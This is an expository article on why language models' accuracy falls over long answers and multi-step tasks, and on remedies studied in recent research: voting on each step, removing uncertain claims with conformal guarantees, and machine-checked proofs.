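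Judges with very different designs can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three recent language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Each model judged pieces of writing against single criteria, and a verdict counted as an error if it disagreed with the human ratings. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected under independence. Part of this overlap may come from errors in the human ratings, since a label that every model confidently contradicts may itself be wrong.

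Rao and Callison-Burch also tried using Jev for the cases where it was confident and passing the rest to a language model. Even with the best possible cutoff, chosen using the correct answers, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The benefit was mainly lower cost, since the language models were at least 16 times as expensive. To find errors that all the judges share, a user needs some answers from outside the panel and has to check cases where the judges agree as well as cases where they disagree.

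## Long tasks and long answers by language models

Language models write one *token* at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model chooses each one on the basis of everything before it, including its own earlier output. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models built this way cannot be reliable over long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

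(1 − e)^n

If the product rule is applied to tokens with an error rate e of 1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would almost never be correct. In slides from March 2024, LeCun called autoregressive language models "doomed" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign (LeCun 2024). LeCun made the same claim at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

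*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and an answer that has gone wrong cannot recover. The formula holds without independence if e is the chance that a token is wrong given that all earlier tokens were right, because the chain rule then gives the same product. But the argument holds only if e stays above some fixed level, however long the answer becomes. If e were 1% for the first token, half that for the second, a third for the third and so on, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 93% of the time.

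Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that errors are neither equally likely nor independent. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. These *key tokens* include factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic, while grammar and the nearby words largely settle the rest. With k key tokens, the chance of a correct answer becomes

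(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If a 1,000-token answer has only 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are almost never wrong, the answer is correct 82% of the time.

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens, k, to grow more slowly than the total number of tokens, n, and perhaps to level off, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. The 9% share of key tokens does not support this. If that share is stable, k grows in proportion to n, and accuracy still falls exponentially, though more slowly. An answer of 1,000 tokens would have 90 key tokens and be correct 40% of the time. An answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about 0.01% of the time. The paper describes its model as a synthesis of earlier findings and does not fit it to data.

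They argue that errors are dependent because a wrong fact or inference leads the model to write more text that agrees with it. The resulting clusters of errors make a fully correct answer more likely for a given average error rate, as they did for the judge with good and bad days. Models can also notice a mistake and correct it later in the same answer. LeCun's formula counts that answer as a failure, but a reader who needs only the final result would not.

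### Keeping a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the same formula into a more hopeful one. If each step of a task succeeds with probability p and the model never recovers from a mistake, its success rate falls to s after about

ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

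They then tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

Sinha and colleagues gave this task to seven models of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been below 96% per turn. Its first-turn accuracy was higher than that, so accuracy must have fallen in later turns.

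To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. This harm was smaller in larger models and almost vanished in three with more than 200 billion parameters. But the more errors the earlier answers contained, the lower the accuracy on turn 100, even in those three. They call this *self-conditioning*. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

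Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it cannot shorten an error-free run. But it makes recovery harder, and it matters to users who can accept a few mistakes, because a model that has made one may go on to make many.

With reasoning switched on, so that they wrote out intermediate thoughts before answering, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. One reason may be that reasoning models are trained to succeed at a task rather than to produce a probable continuation. Another may be that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation. Telling those models to check their own answers did not completely remove self-conditioning.

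Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words each model could add up at once while being correct at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models failed beyond six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would correspond to one error in about 9,800 steps. A sum is an easy case, though, because a model can add up parts of the list separately and combine the subtotals, which is impossible when each step needs the result of the one before.

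### Accuracy that collapses

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) directly tested the assumption of a constant error rate. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one simple operation N times: moving each letter of a string one place along the alphabet, adding two long numbers, or multiplying *Pauli strings*, which are rows of symbols from quantum physics with a small multiplication table and an overall factor to track. The models could not use calculators or run code. For most lengths, each model was given about 100 problems, and an answer counted only if it was entirely correct.

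With independent errors at a constant rate, each additional item would reduce accuracy by the same percentage. The data rejected this on all 19 combinations of model and task for which they drew a curve. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for short strings and then collapsed. The length at which it passed 50% ranged from 7 to 344 items. They describe the collapse with the formula

exp(−β × N × α^(N − 1))

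where β is the error rate on the shortest task and α sets how quickly that rate grows with length. If α is 1, the rate is constant. With β at 0.001 and α at 1.03, which is within the range they found, accuracy is 81% for 50 items, 15% for 100 and practically zero for 150. A constant error rate that gave 81% for 50 items would give 65% for 100 and 53% for 150.

Three other formulas for a sharp collapse fitted about as well, so the data give little reason to prefer this one. Hou and colleagues conclude that the errors depend on one another, but the curves alone show only that the error rate per item rises with task length, not what causes the rise. If errors clustered without a change in their average rate, perfect answers would become more common.

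Splitting a task also tests whether the error rate is constant. If it were constant at 1% per item, two halves of 50 items would be as likely to contain an error as one task of 100, because 0.99^50 × 0.99^50 = 0.99^100. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied Pauli strings in two parts, the length at which it was right half the time rose from about 80 to 136, and with three parts it rose to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it joined the parts. Even when every part was right, it combined two parts correctly only 82% of the time and three parts 76%.

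Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism. A language model's *attention* determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They suppose that small errors in this weighting add up over a long task, and that the output goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. If c is the length of the task, the accuracy is

γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

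Here Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function, which stops the same integral early. The formula has two adjustable parameters: r reflects the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the output could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

When r is 0.0001, this formula gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Like the formula of Hou and colleagues, it starts with a plateau and then drops sharply, but it approaches zero much more slowly.

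Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models, using about 200,000 prompts, and found a good fit in almost every case. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they prescribed one method in the prompt, the formula fitted. This explanation is plausible, though they arrived at it only after the failure. They also used their theory to reduce errors in multiplication, by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials first, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

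All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the lengths at which accuracy collapsed are out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures long work differently. It estimates the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding from early 2025 that this length was doubling every seven months. METR counts only the final result, and a model that writes software can run it, find errors and fix them, so the measure doesn't show how many steps a model can complete without error.

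### A million moves without an error

When every step of a task must be right, repeating the whole task until an attempt succeeds discards the steps that earlier attempts got right. Suppose a task has two parts, and a model gets each right 30% of the time. Eight attempts at the whole task give a 53% chance that at least one gets both parts right. Eight separate attempts at each part give an 89% chance of at least one right answer to each, and these can be combined if someone can recognise them. Liu and colleagues gave eight open reasoning models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems to solve in one answer. On average, a single attempt got both right 8.2% of the time, and allowing up to 128 attempts raised this only to 33.3%.

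In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) corrected errors at every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution in one answer usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

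Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call. No call contained a long history, so earlier mistakes and long inputs could not mislead the model. Its error rate per move changed little as the number of disks grew.

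For each move, the program kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that the right answer gets each vote with probability p, and that a single wrong answer gets all the rest, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and exchange the right and wrong votes. The new series ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

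1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance that all n moves are right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−n)

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle when the model is 99% accurate on each move.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
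| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

At this accuracy a right vote is 99 times as likely as a wrong one, so each additional vote in the required lead k makes errors about 99 times rarer. A task can then be 99 times as long for the same expected number of errors, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves n. A lead of four takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, or 4.3 million calls for the whole puzzle. A lead of five would be enough for 100 million moves.

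A less accurate model needs many more votes. For a 95% chance of solving the puzzle without an error, a model with 90% accuracy per move needs a lead of eight votes, which takes about 10 votes per move. A model with 60% accuracy needs a lead of 42, which takes about 210 votes per move.

Each vote must also cover only a small step. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely right, and two replies would hardly ever agree. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that voting on final totals barely increased the length of the sums a model could handle.

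For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, because they estimated it would be the cheapest OpenAI model for the task. It erred on roughly one move in 1,000, and at that rate requiring a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the run without an error. The program completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves took three rounds of voting, but one took 18.

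The calculation assumes that a model's errors on the same move are independent. As a check, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. At a rate of one error in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, so most errors did not repeat. The check was too small to rule out a few moves in a million that the model repeatedly gets wrong.

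In the full run, the first two votes were sometimes both wrong. If errors were independent, this would have happened on only one or two of the million moves. It happened much more often when the program accepted very long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model had become stuck in a loop of confused reasoning. The program therefore discarded long or badly formatted replies and asked again. Such replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average accuracy, but it removed many of the double errors, which can determine whether all million steps succeed.

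Discarding replies cannot help with a move on which the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, and one such move would probably spoil the run. If the model gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer led by three would select the wrong one 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of four would raise that to 84%.

The puzzle also suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Each position had one right next move, and the program could count votes by looking for identical answers. In a long legal or scientific analysis, someone must divide the work into steps, two good answers may use different words, and the model's accuracy on each step may be unknown in advance. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from a version that divides multiplication problems into steps by itself,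 but they leave open whether every important task can be divided finely enough.

### Asserting less

An answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this by removing an answer's least certain claims until the probability that all the remaining claims are correct reaches a chosen level, such as 80%.

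1. A language model answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The most successful method generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many of them supported the claim.
3. People check every claim in the answers to a set of sample questions. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest cutoff that leaves only right claims, and that would still do so if they raised it.
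4. They choose a cutoff high enough for the desired share of the sample answers, and remove every claim below it from new answers.

With 49 sample questions and a target of 80%, the researchers would sort the 49 cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the 40th. If a new question comes from the same source as the samples, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 positions below, between or above those 49. The chance that the 40th cutoff is high enough is therefore at least 40 in 50, or 80%.

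This reasoning does not assume that the claims in an answer are independent, because it counts whole answers without errors. The author in the preface paradox used the same kind of evidence when judging a new book by the record of earlier ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the procedure with GPT-4, which much better models have since replaced, on 50 questions from each of three sets. On short biographies, only about a quarter of the original answers were fully correct, and removing about half the claims raised this share to about 80%. On questions people typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, from around 75%. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims had a similar effect.

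Most of the improvement on biographies must have come from removing the claims that were more likely to be wrong, rather than from removing many claims. If an answer has ten claims that are each 87% likely to be right, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right 25% of the time. Removing five claims at random would raise that only to 50%.

The shorter answers are less useful. The procedure removed the date and place of birth and an award nomination from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, leaving only a general account of his career. It removed everything from a biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the model advised the user to try a search engine. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 got one of three terms wrong. The procedure removed that term and the final answer, and left the user to finish the calculation.

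The guarantee also applies only to the average over all questions. If 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, a 90% guarantee would hold even if 98% of answers to the easy questions were right but only 58% of answers to the hard ones were. A user who asks mostly hard questions would get much lower reliability than stated. The guarantee can fail altogether if the questions people ask change after the researchers set the cutoff.

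Removing claims one by one can also break an argument, because a later step may depend on a removed claim. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4o draw a graph of how the claims depend on each other. Their procedure keeps a claim only if it also keeps all the claims that support it. It sets the cutoff from sample answers as before, but counts an answer as right only if every step follows from the earlier steps, the question or accepted facts.

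On mathematics problems, this method reached 90% reliability while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The original method fell short of the requested reliability under the stricter standard. However, only 64% of the error-free answers contained a correct final result.

The model can still use the shortened argument as a starting point. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked it to complete the argument, the share of answers with errors fell from 28% to 11%. The share was 17% when the model started from arguments shortened by the original method. But the completed answers contain new claims, so the guarantee no longer covers them. The method also depends on the graph, and GPT-4o had trouble building one for long arguments.

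### Checking every step by machine

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, the user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Language models now write many such proofs. A model can make any number of mistakes and still reach a valid proof, because the kernel rejects each faulty step and the model can try again.

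In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, the reliability of a long chain depended on how often a check accepted a wrong step. A sound kernel never accepts one, so a proof of 100,000 steps that passes is as certain as a proof of ten. The length affects only the time it takes to find the proof, and thousands of failed attempts do no harm if one passes.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) builds this property into a mathematical model of systems in which several AI programs propose and check parts of a task. A checker in the model may fail to reply, but it never approves a wrong step. The paper illustrates the model with a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step wrongly gives 2k + 2j as 2(k + j + 1) instead of 2(k + j). A check that covers several steps passes only if all of them are right, so a pass confirms every step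 in the group. If the check fails, at least one step is wrong, but the faulty step can be identified only when other checks have already cleared the rest.

The assumption that a checker never approves a wrong step fits proof kernels much better than most other checkers. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik note that a program can pass a fixed set of tests and still be wrong, and their theory does not cover such errors. A language model that reviews another model's work can also confidently approve a mistake.

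Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite Hilbert, a system that combines AI programs in four roles with Lean's checker, as an example of what a proof kernel makes possible. Hilbert proved 99.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test of formal mathematics. It had no proof that Lean accepted for the rest, so a user can see which problems it failed.

Readers of a machine-checked proof do not need to check its steps, but they do need to read the theorem and a few definitions to confirm that it proves the right statement. For the theorem about even numbers, the formal definition of "even" must match what mathematicians mean by the word, because the proof checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. This kind of checking works only for material that can be stated in a formal language, which rules out a biography or a legal opinion.
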